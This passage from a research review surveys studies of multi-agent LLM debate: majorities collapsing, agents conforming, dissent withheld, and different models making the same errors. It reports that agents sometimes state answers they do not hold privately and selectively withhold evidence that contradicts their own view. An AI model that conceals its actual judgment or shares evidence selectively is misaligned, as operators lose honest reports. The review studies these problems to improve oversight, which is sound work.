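The Qwen figure is misleading. Four of the six Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched on, and most of their responses stopped before stating a final answer, probably because of a length limit. The software then guessed the answer from the unfinished text. When Li and colleagues reran these four models with extended reasoning off, their collapse rates fell from 22–48% to 2.4–6.5%, which brings the family average to about 4%. An operator should check that the length limit allowed agents to finish their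 answers before blaming discussion for a collapse.

How often agents revise their answers during debate is a poor measure of harm. Llama-3.1-8B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 revised theirs at almost the same rate (0.726 and 0.705), but Llama lost correct majorities about four times as often.

Disagreement among the first answers is a better warning sign. Across nine models, when a debate that collapsed was compared with one that kept its correct majority, the collapsed debate had more initial disagreement about 88% of the time. However, early disagreement also precedes many corrections. An operator who sees a two-to-one split knows that the majority might change, but not whether the change would fix an error or introduce one.

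### The cost of protecting first opinions

If many debates collapse in the first round, the simplest way to protect the first majority is to freeze the debate. This means ignoring the discussion and returning the majority of the first answers, as a plain vote would. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying 6,525 of the recorded debates. Freezing all of them would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

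They score a remedy by giving a weight to each kind of change:

net value = (weight of a collapse × collapses prevented) − (weight of a correction × corrections lost)

Freezing every debate prevents 251 collapses but also prevents 804 corrections, so with equal weights it scores 251 − 804 = −553. If a collapse counts twice as much as a correction, the score is 502 − 804 = −302, and if it counts four times as much, the score is 1,004 − 804 = +200. Freezing breaks even when a collapse counts 3.2 times as much as a correction, but this ratio varies greatly between models.

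| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Weight of a collapse needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All four | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

Qwen3-4B alone accounts for more than half of the lost corrections. Without it, a collapse would need to count only 1.7 times as much as a correction, rather than 3.2 times. At equal weights, the result has the same sign for all four models, but an operator should not assume that the 3.2 figure applies to another population.

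Li and colleagues tested a more selective rule that might have kept most of the corrections. It was meant to predict which debates would destroy correct answers, based on how readily each model gave up its answers when challenged beforehand. They tuned the rule on three models and tested it on the fourth. The best version never froze a debate, because every version that froze any prevented more corrections than losses of correct answers on the three tuning models.

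Another rule restored the first majority answer whenever the majority changed in round 1. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, an apparent net gain of 18, but all of the collapses in this set came from the four Qwen models with unfinished responses. After the rerun, it prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

Choi and colleagues had already estimated how accurate debate could be if agents never abandoned correct answers. In one version of their five-agent debates, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate, while the others could still revise theirs. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a plain vote. This rule requires the answer key, so nobody could use it on an open question.

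They also tested two rules that need no answer key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority answer. In the other, each agent adopted that majority answer with a probability of 30%. These rules raised accuracy after five rounds to 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below a plain vote. Both rules made agents conform more, so less conformity does not always mean better answers.

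The same accounting applies to any remedy that makes agents hold on to their first opinions, including a reward for continuing to disagree. The operator should count both the collapses the remedy prevents and the corrections it prevents, because counting only the collapses will always make having no discussion seem best. The operator should also decide how to weight the two before seeing the results. Giving collapses a high weight makes sense if a group that abandons the right hypothesis will stop testing it. Equal weights make more sense if the group will soon run a decisive test whatever it believes.

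### Right answers that the team discards

The collapse table counts only majorities. If one agent out of ten starts with the right answer and the group never adopts it, the debate counts as unrepaired, just like a debate in which no agent knew the answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates these cases by comparing how often a team answered correctly with how often at least one member produced the correct answer.

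Each team had ten copies of a small model, and each copy read the other nine's answers in two rounds of revision. The experiments covered three models and two sets of problems. When Ministral-3-8B worked on arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, at least one copy produced the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but the team answered only 20.7% correctly. That gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest. The other five combinations of model and problem set had gaps of 5.7 to 24.3 points.

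These gaps partly reflect lucky guesses, not just knowledge that the team threw away. One of the two sets had four-option multiple-choice questions. If ten agents guessed at random, at least one would be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and nobody could tell which one. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the arithmetic problems, where the answer is a number, so the 32.3-point gap there is stronger evidence of lost knowledge.

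Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran teams whose members revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. On the arithmetic problems, these Ministral teams reached 48.3% accuracy, more than twice that of the debating teams. In the debates, after reading their peers' responses, agents abandoned correct answers 70.0% of the time and corrected wrong ones 10.7% of the time. Across all models and tasks, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as private revision and was never more accurate.

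A token limit may explain part of the Ministral result. Agents could write only 350 tokens per turn on the arithmetic problems, and Ministral wrote more when it read its peers' answers, so the limit may have hurt the debating teams more. On the multiple-choice questions, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral's results with private revision and with debate differed by only 3.3 points.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with teams of three and found the opposite. In twelve combinations of model and question set, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. Much of this difference arose because three agents who revise separately may end with three different answers, and Li and colleagues counted such ties as wrong. When they instead gave each tie credit equal to the chance of picking the right answer from it at random, the difference shrank, ranging from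 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties by the agents' stated confidence, so a tie could still yield the right answer.

Together, the two experiments suggest that most of the benefit of debate among copies of one model comes from thinking again and from settling ties. An operator should therefore compare debate with both the first vote and the same number of rounds of private revision, to avoid crediting discussion with gains from extra thinking.

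### How the first majority prevails

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) traces how three copies of a model come to agree. It compares debate with a "reflection" condition, in which the agents revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. The experiments used three models of eight to ten billion parameters each and 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety, 1,700 of which had a reference answer.

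In debates that began with two agents against one and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In the other 17% to 27%, it moved to the lone agent's answer or a new one. If agents copied one another at random until they all agreed, the initial majority's answer would win two-thirds of the time, so it won only somewhat more often than random copying would produce.

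Debate was slightly more accurate than the first vote, by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third. But all three agents also gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, in which each agent revised its answer privately. The share of questions where this happened was higher by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points for the three models. An operator who stops the group once it agrees would therefore be misled more often after debate than after reflection.

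The agents also lost most of their independence. Batra and colleagues measured this with the formula for effective voters that Kohli applied to the nine judges. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had split the agents at the start, each group of three counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Agreement among three agents who have debated at length is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

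Agents often changed their minds before they wrote anything. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them choose an answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, this choice already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The other two models showed similar but smaller differences. The explanation an agent writes after changing its mind therefore often doesn't describe how it reached the new answer, so reading the transcript is a poor substitute for recording answers before and after each exchange.

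The results are quite different for logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which every character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time and then voted on every role.

Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are far larger than those in the multiple-choice experiments, probably because an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements. It also helped that many teams mixed stronger and weaker models and that a separate supervising model broke ties. The agents also did much more reasoning in the debate than in their first attempt, and no comparison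 group did the same amount of reasoning alone.

Even in these puzzles, agents in a wrong majority usually failed to correct their answers. They moved to the right answer between 3.6% and 34.4% of the time, with stronger models doing so more often, while agents that started a round in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Though rare, these corrections had the strongest positive association with the final score. Groups with no clear majority at the start also did better than Wu and colleagues would have predicted from the groups' initial accuracy and the puzzle's difficulty. This is evidence that early disagreement helps, but nobody assigned the disagreement at random, so it does not prove that adding more would help.

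### Whether debate changes expected accuracy

In the theory Choi and colleagues propose in *Debate or Vote*, each peer's answer adds one unit of confidence, and an agent's confidence in the right answer is a martingale. Like a gambler's money in a fair game, it may rise or fall but stays the same on average.

The proof assumes that each agent is exactly as confident in the right answer as the agents whose answers it reads are on average. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the group's collective confidence. They also measured the average accuracy of individual agents and found that it barely changed from round to round.

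The 804 corrections against 251 collapses are consistent with the theory, because the theorem is about the average agent while the collapse table is about the majority, whose accuracy can change even when the average doesn't. A debate that leaves average accuracy unchanged hurts a group that is usually right and helps one that is usually wrong. In the earlier example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time and their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If discussion brings them to full agreement without changing their average accuracy, the group will be right only 70% of the time. If each agent is instead right 40% of the time, the vote before discussion is right 35.2% of the time and the agreed answer is right 40% of the time.

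This can explain some of the net corrections that Li and colleagues found, because their small models were often wrong at the start. It cannot explain all of them, because the effect can add at most about ten percentage points for three equally accurate agents that end in full agreement. Qwen3-4B, whose first majority was right 45.3% of the time, gained 19 points.

The individual agents must therefore have become more accurate, and the simplest explanation is that they worked through the question again. Choi's model leaves this out, since its agents only count answers. Li and colleagues' later experiments with the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b give a rough idea of how much reworking the question matters. On 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, debate added 81 correct answers to the first vote's total, and private revision added about 55. On 1,324 difficult mathematics problems, debate added 71 and private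 revision about 21, so the peers contributed most of the gain there. In both sets, many of the added correct answers came from questions where the first vote was tied.

The evidence that a plain vote beats debate also depends on the task. In Choi and colleagues' main test with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's lead over the debate procedure with the best average came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate procedure scored 76%. Across the other six sets of questions, the vote averaged 73.2% and the same debate procedure averaged 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, their other main model, the vote still led by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded.

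Several later papers build on the theory to study what would make debate better than neutral. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents give more weight to confident answers. Suppose right answers tend to come with more confidence, so that they count for 1.2 units and wrong ones for 0.8. An agent that starts with seven of its ten units on the right answer and reads three equally good peers will rise from 70% to about 72% on average. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the agent would gain nothing. The paper also proves that more varied first answers can help by making the group more likely to start with the right one, although the debate itself remains neutral.

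*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, in which each agent judges the arguments it has read as well as counting the answers. If training makes this critique favour the correct answer, expected accuracy rises with each round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, which requires a "correct seed", at least one answer in the debate that fits the right explanation well.

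Batra and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B moved further towards its peers' answer when shown only their reasoning than when shown only the answer. This supports the idea that agents do more than count how many peers hold each answer. But an argument can be persuasive without being correct, and debate improves accuracy only if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the neutral theory as a null hypothesis and reports that real debates can depart from it. Some of its experiments used groups of agents made by slightly altering one model's weights. In these groups, debate did better than a vote, and it helped more when the right answer was more often among the first proposals but not yet in the majority. The groups still failed to use some of the right answers they had. If this result holds more widely, an operator should first make sure that at least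 one agent proposes the right answer, and then check that the others can recognise it.

### From benchmark questions to open research

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a short list of options or a single checkable answer. Li and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, look things up or gather evidence over time, the main things a research agent does. Most of the models were small, and several were more than a year old, so the collapse rates themselves are weak evidence of how a population built from the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

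Open research also differs from a benchmark in ways that a better model would not remove. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, but a research group may not have thought of the right hypothesis. The evidence in a benchmark debate is fixed, so a wrong consensus means one wrong answer, while in research it can stop the experiments that would have exposed the mistake. On the other hand, a single agent with a decisive result can overturn a research consensus, but would usually be outvoted in these debates.

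The most serious difficulty is that nobody can fill in the table while the answer is unknown. An operator can partly get around this by using research questions that the organisation has settled but not published, such as which of several changes to a training method worked best. Each agent would first record a private answer, then the group would discuss the question and choose which experiments to run. The operator could count collapses and corrections after the discussion and again after the experiments. If the experiments repair most of the collapses with little time or compute, the operator has less reason to protect first opinions. If the group tends not to run the experiments that would reveal its mistakes, each collapse should count for much more.

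## Finding out why the agents agree

An operator who finds that a group of agents agrees too early needs to know why, because rewarding dissent addresses only some of the causes. Agents may keep a different view to themselves, adopt the view they hear from others, or think alike before they communicate. All three can produce the same unanimous vote, but an operator can tell them apart by comparing what agents say in public, what they answer in private, and what they answer without ever seeing one another's work.

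### A model of withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a simple model that covers both silence and adoption. A group faces a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent holds a private answer and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. In each round, an agent looks at the latest statements of several others. If most of them contradict its private answer, it does one of two things:

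- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer in private with probability *a*, the adoption rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. It then reconsiders with a probability of *ρ* times the share of statements that contradict it. An agent that reconsiders ends on the right answer with probability *r*.

An agent that agrees with the majority states its answer, and reconsiders it in the same way if some of the statements it sees contradict that answer.

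The important case is a group in which almost everyone is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are right, and that *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4. The ten right agents see only wrong statements. On average, four of them go along with the majority, and two of those four adopt the wrong answer. The other six state the right answer. Everyone they see contradicts them, so all six reconsider, and an average of 1.2 end up wrong.

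Their six statements also reach agents that are wrong. If each agent sees five others, a statement reaches five agents but makes up only a fifth of what each of them sees, so on average it makes one wrong agent reconsider. The six statements therefore lead to six reconsiderations, 4.8 of which end on the right answer. The group now has 10 − 2 − 1.2 + 4.8 = 11.6 right agents, so the minority is growing. If *c* is 0.7 instead, the same arithmetic gives 10 − 3.5 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 8.3, and the minority is dying out.

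In general, each right answer that an agent states wins *ρr* agents over and loses *ρ*(1 − *r*). The difference is the net correction rate, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which is 0.6 in the example. In each round, the number of right agents is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority therefore grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that the agents won over by open dissent must outnumber those lost to adoption. Solving for c gives the highest withholding rate at which a correct minority can still grow:

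c\* = γ / (γ + a)

In the example, this threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. (In the full model, agents react to statements from the round before. This delay changes how fast the minority grows or shrinks but doesn't move the threshold.)

If agents never adopt what they state, *a* is 0 and the threshold is 1, so silence alone cannot trap the group. Quiet agents keep their views, and the few that speak gradually persuade others. If *r* is 0.5 or less, reconsidering is no better than guessing, and a small correct minority cannot grow even if every agent states its view.

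The threshold applies only to recovery from a wrong consensus. If every agent is right, the group stays right at any withholding rate, as long as *γ* is positive. Recovery is also easier on questions with several wrong answers, because the agents that are wrong may disagree with one another.

### The rates in nine models

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates in teams built from nine language models. Their main task was a mock hiring panel of five agents, who all read a briefing with three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with two points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and preferred the weaker one. Up to three better-informed agents had notes that put the stronger candidate ahead, and the panel's combined notes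 always favoured the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its notes.

In a separate call, the experimenters showed each agent the same material and asked for an answer that nobody else would see. They then took the rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the public majority's answer. The share of these rounds in which the agent went on to state the majority's answer gives *c*. Among those cases, the share in which its private answer had moved as well gives *a*. For *γ*, they compared how often agents that faced dissent moved from the wrong answer to the right one with how often they moved from right to wrong.

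The measured *c* is therefore broader than withholding in the usual sense, because it includes agents that have changed their minds as well as agents that still give a different answer in private.

The experimenters also varied the instructions. One version asked for honest answers and said, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Another told agents that the team valued agreement, that public contradiction had negative consequences, and that they would be evaluated on team cohesion as well as correctness. Withholding rose with the pressure to conform. The further a team's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a plain vote.

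The task affected withholding about as much as the instructions did. Agents withheld least on a test where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on medical cases where most private clues were neutral. Research agents might also speak up more when they can point to an experimental result.

The seven models that reason at length before they answer withheld less than the other two, yet they stayed above their threshold under all three instructions. Their private answers usually moved to the majority along with their public ones, and this high adoption rate lowered the threshold. The experimenters then switched reasoning off in five of these models and turned it down as far as possible in a sixth. Withholding didn't change consistently, but net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six.

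High adoption can reflect the evidence agents have shared rather than pressure to conform. In most of the reasoning models' rounds that counted as withholding, the notes already shared also favoured the majority. An agent that counts the visible points and changes its answer is doing what the task requires. Part of the problem was that reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own answer and keep back those that pointed to the right one. An operator who sees high adoption should therefore check what evidence the agents have shared before blaming conformity.

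To test whether withholding private answers causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues controlled the public statements of four models. When their software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, discussion brought almost no gain. When it published every agent's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public answers had already matched their private ones.

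The threshold is better for comparing settings than for predicting results. Groups with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, mainly because agents disclosed decisive evidence, which the model leaves out. On one set of multi-step questions, the estimated *γ* was always negative, so the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped. The estimate of *a* also depends on how the experimenter asks for the private answer. When agents gave their public and private answers in one reply, more rounds looked like silence and fewer looked like adoption. Dissent was not randomly assigned, so *γ* describes how answers changed when dissent was present but does not show that dissent caused the change.

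### What a payment for speaking can change

Rewarding agents for stating a minority view lowers *c* but does not change *a*. In the first example, a reward that lowers the withholding rate from 0.7 to 0.4 moves the group below the threshold, and the correct minority starts to grow.

Now suppose the adoption rate is 0.9 and the net correction rate is only 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1. The same reward slows the decline, so that ten correct agents become seven after one round instead of four, but the minority still disappears. A correct minority could grow only if the reward made agents speak up more than 90% of the time.

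An agent whose private answer has already moved to the majority's also has no dissent to report, so if the operator rewards honest statements, the agent will repeat the majority's answer. If the operator rewards disagreement, the agent may state an answer it no longer gives in private. Such statements are worse evidence, so agents that reconsider after hearing them are less likely to end up right. This lowers *r*, and with it the threshold, so rewarding disagreement could partly undo its own benefit.

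Like a reward for dissent, an instruction to be honest affects how often agents voice disagreement they hold privately, and it takes almost no effort to add. The operator should try the instruction first and consider rewarding dissent only if the agents' private and public answers still differ.

### What remains of an abandoned answer

Even a private answer may understate the disagreement that remains, because Mansuri and colleagues included everyone's published answers in the private question. Ni and Zou avoided this problem by reading models' internal activity. They found that models that gave in to unanimous scripted peers often still represented the unstated middle step of their original answer.

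How often models gave in to their peers depended heavily on whether their prompt included their own earlier answer. When it did, three peers persuaded the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 8% of questions. When Ni and Zou replaced the answer with a note that the agent had submitted one, the figure rose to 89%. It also rose for Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%, and for Gemma-4-E4B, from 25% to 36%, but fell for Llama-3.1-8B, from 90% to 71%. Keeping an agent's first answer in its prompt is therefore a simple way to make some models, though not all, less likely to give in.

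All four models still represented the original middle step when they gave in to the majority, even with the earlier answer hidden. They had evidently worked it out again from the question while stating the majority's answer. An operator who wants the original view could therefore ask a fresh copy of the model that has read nothing from its peers.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the retained step could still affect the answer. If a question's middle step was Spain, for example, they added the internal pattern for "Spain" to the activity of a model that had given in. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they added the pattern for an unrelated middle step. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error meet. The method had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

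These results give reason to doubt that every agent that joins the majority has been persuaded. However, agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind their peers' answer, so traces of both views were present on average. A missing trace also proves little about persuasion, because the original step became hard to detect in three of the four models when a coordinator simply told agents what to say.

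Most of the evidence comes from scripted peers and simple facts that the models already knew. In free debates among copies of a model, only Llama gave in to a wrong answer often enough to check (29 cases), and those agents retained the original step. But in the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, a vote based on the decoded internal answers was no more accurate than a vote on the stated ones. Reading a model's activity can help detect silent disagreement, but it hasn't improved how the answer is chosen.

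### Disagreement that disappears without pressure

Agents can also stop disagreeing simply by thinking again. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In a slightly larger set of programs, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judges had been shown.

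Shu repeated the second round with less information from peers. The results for 280 programs show that most of the new agreement, which looks like conformity, arises even without peers.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other judges, only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
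| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

The judges were initially unanimous on 43.2% of these programs. Having them look again without seeing their peers' verdicts produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity that full debate produced, and showing them the real verdicts brought this to 91.5%. Adding the peers' reasoning raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points, and some of that may come from the longer prompt. Peers mainly influenced which way the judges changed their verdicts. Even when the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes went towards the displayed majority.

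Because disagreement disappears so easily, an operator should save the agents' first answers and use them before asking the agents to reconsider. In Shu's first round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, but the vote was split on 16 of them, a sign that the majority might be wrong. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

These figures describe relatively easy programs. Shu dropped 277 of the original 600 after the first exchange because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, and the dropped programs were much more contested. Almost all of these failures involved one judge. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%.

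*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for individual agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered those questions again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time. In the first condition it saw nothing from its peers, in the second it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

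The agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from their peers and 47% when they saw their peers' answers. Most of the changes they made after seeing peers' answers also occurred without them, so Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if an agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where the agent had kept its answer when alone.

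Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after it saw its peers' reasoning. Slightly more of those switches introduced an error (166) than corrected one (146). Conformity could also help only some of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, because about half of them had no peer with the right answer.

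The researchers then predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of giving in, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

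A reward for holding out would probably run into the same problem on an open question, where no answer key exists.

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers without peers, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. An operator has to measure this rate for the agents in use. Using another model's rate could mean mistaking ordinary instability for conformity or missing real conformity.

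### Agents that think alike from the start

If agents form the same view independently, there is no minority to silence or persuade. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested whether this happens when models propose research ideas. They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 50 materials science and 52 biology papers. Each model proposed a new hypothesis to extend each paper, ten separate times. The researchers then converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were.

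For the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different providers. Identical texts score 1, and hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39. Changing the provider added some variety, but much less than changing the paper.

To estimate how many different ideas a set contains, Bisht and colleagues used the Vendi score. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of hypotheses, divided by the number of hypotheses. The eigenvalues of this table are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variety is spread over separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

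Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues

Ten identical hypotheses have one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0, so they score 1. Ten hypotheses with no similarity have ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and score 10. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 have eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.18 and count as about 1.6 distinct ideas. At a similarity of 0.72, they count as about 1.5.

For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, while one hypothesis from each of ten models counted as 3.6. For the biology papers, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so these scores are a more realistic maximum than 10.

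The score measures how similar the texts are in meaning, so it may miss differences that matter to an experimenter. Two hypotheses about the same material can score as similar even if they predict opposite results. The prompt also told the models to build on a gap in the paper, which narrowed the range of sensible replies. The study had no comparison group of scientists, so we don't know how much more varied human proposals would have been. Bisht and colleagues suspect that models converge because they learn from the same literature and because later training favours answers that human raters find familiar. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

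Forecasting models also share errors, like the panel of judges that Kohli measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective voters, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people worth about 1.9 to 2.5. This comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other work. Some shared error is also unavoidable in forecasting, because an unlikely event surprises everyone.

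*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that thirty numerical estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Multiple-choice tests show shared mistakes more directly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 71 models, in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

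Some of these errors come from shared habits. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined cases in which all four models in a panel agreed on a wrong answer. In one, all four gave a chemical reaction's energy per mole, the usual convention, while the answer key gave it per gram. More discussion would probably not expose this kind of mistake, because no model has a reason to dispute it.

Training the same model again with a different random seed adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that differed only in their seed and found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models in the same panel. The second copy added only 0.11 of an independent judge, so different models are still the better choice.

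Giving agents different opinions at the start may not help for long. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing positions on ethical and political questions. After three rounds, in 59% to 76% of cases, the group's majority gave the same answer as the same model did when asked directly. The percentage depended on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. A random yes-or-no answer would match about half the time.

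The discussions also lost many of the facts that mattered to the question. A prompt that made agents stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many of these facts they kept, so it can preserve disagreement without the evidence that made it useful. Groups that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 59.8% of the important facts on news questions, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT versions, so mixing models may preserve more evidence.

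Rewarding agents for speaking up achieves little when none of them has a different view. Rewarding them for working on something different could move them to other hypotheses, but the operator would have to check that the ideas differ in substance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow only a few templates. Scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal this, so the operator needs to measure the diversity of the whole set, for example with the Vendi score.

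### Four answers from each agent

An operator can separate these causes by collecting four answers from each agent: two given alone, one given privately after it has seen the others' work, and one stated publicly.

Suppose five agents discuss why a training run failed. At first, three blame the data and two blame the learning rate, but after one round all five publicly blame the data. If the two still blame the learning rate when asked privately, they are hiding their disagreement. If they keep that answer when they reconsider alone but give it up in private after seeing the others' work, they have adopted the majority's view. If they switch even when they reconsider alone, they would have changed their minds without seeing the others' work.

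If all five agents blame the data from the start, the records cannot show whether they share a bias or are right. The operator can then test the same agents on questions the organisation has already settled and see whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Before trying to prevent adoption, the operator should check what caused it. If the two agents switched because another agent showed them a corrupted data file, the discussion worked. If they saw only three votes blaming the data, the operator should have somebody test the learning rate before ruling it out.

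| Cause | Sign | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep quiet | Private answers differ from public ones | Ask for honest answers and publish those given in private; if dissent stays hidden, reward honest statements |
| Agents adopt what they hear | Answers hold when agents think again alone, but change in private after they see the others' answers | Save first answers, run tests before discussion, and share evidence on both sides |
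| Agents think alike | First answers already match, and agents make the same mistakes on settled questions | Vary the models, information or assignments; reward different work, not different opinions |

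## Keeping hypotheses apart without a reward

Before rewarding dissent, an operator can assign different hypotheses to different agents, or limit when agents see one another's work. Both are easy to try, because they only require changing the prompts or the software that passes messages. The best evidence so far favours giving agents different starting directions and letting them share results freely. Isolation has had more mixed results, since agents that work alone can't build on one another's successes.

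### Anthropic's nine researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the clearest test of assigned directions. They gave an open problem in AI safety to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The problem is a small-scale version of one people may someday face, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the researcher has to use those labels to train a stronger model. Ideally, the stronger model ends up much better than the weak one.

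In the main experiment, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the 20-point gap and scores 0.25, while one that brings it to 79% scores 0.95.

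Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

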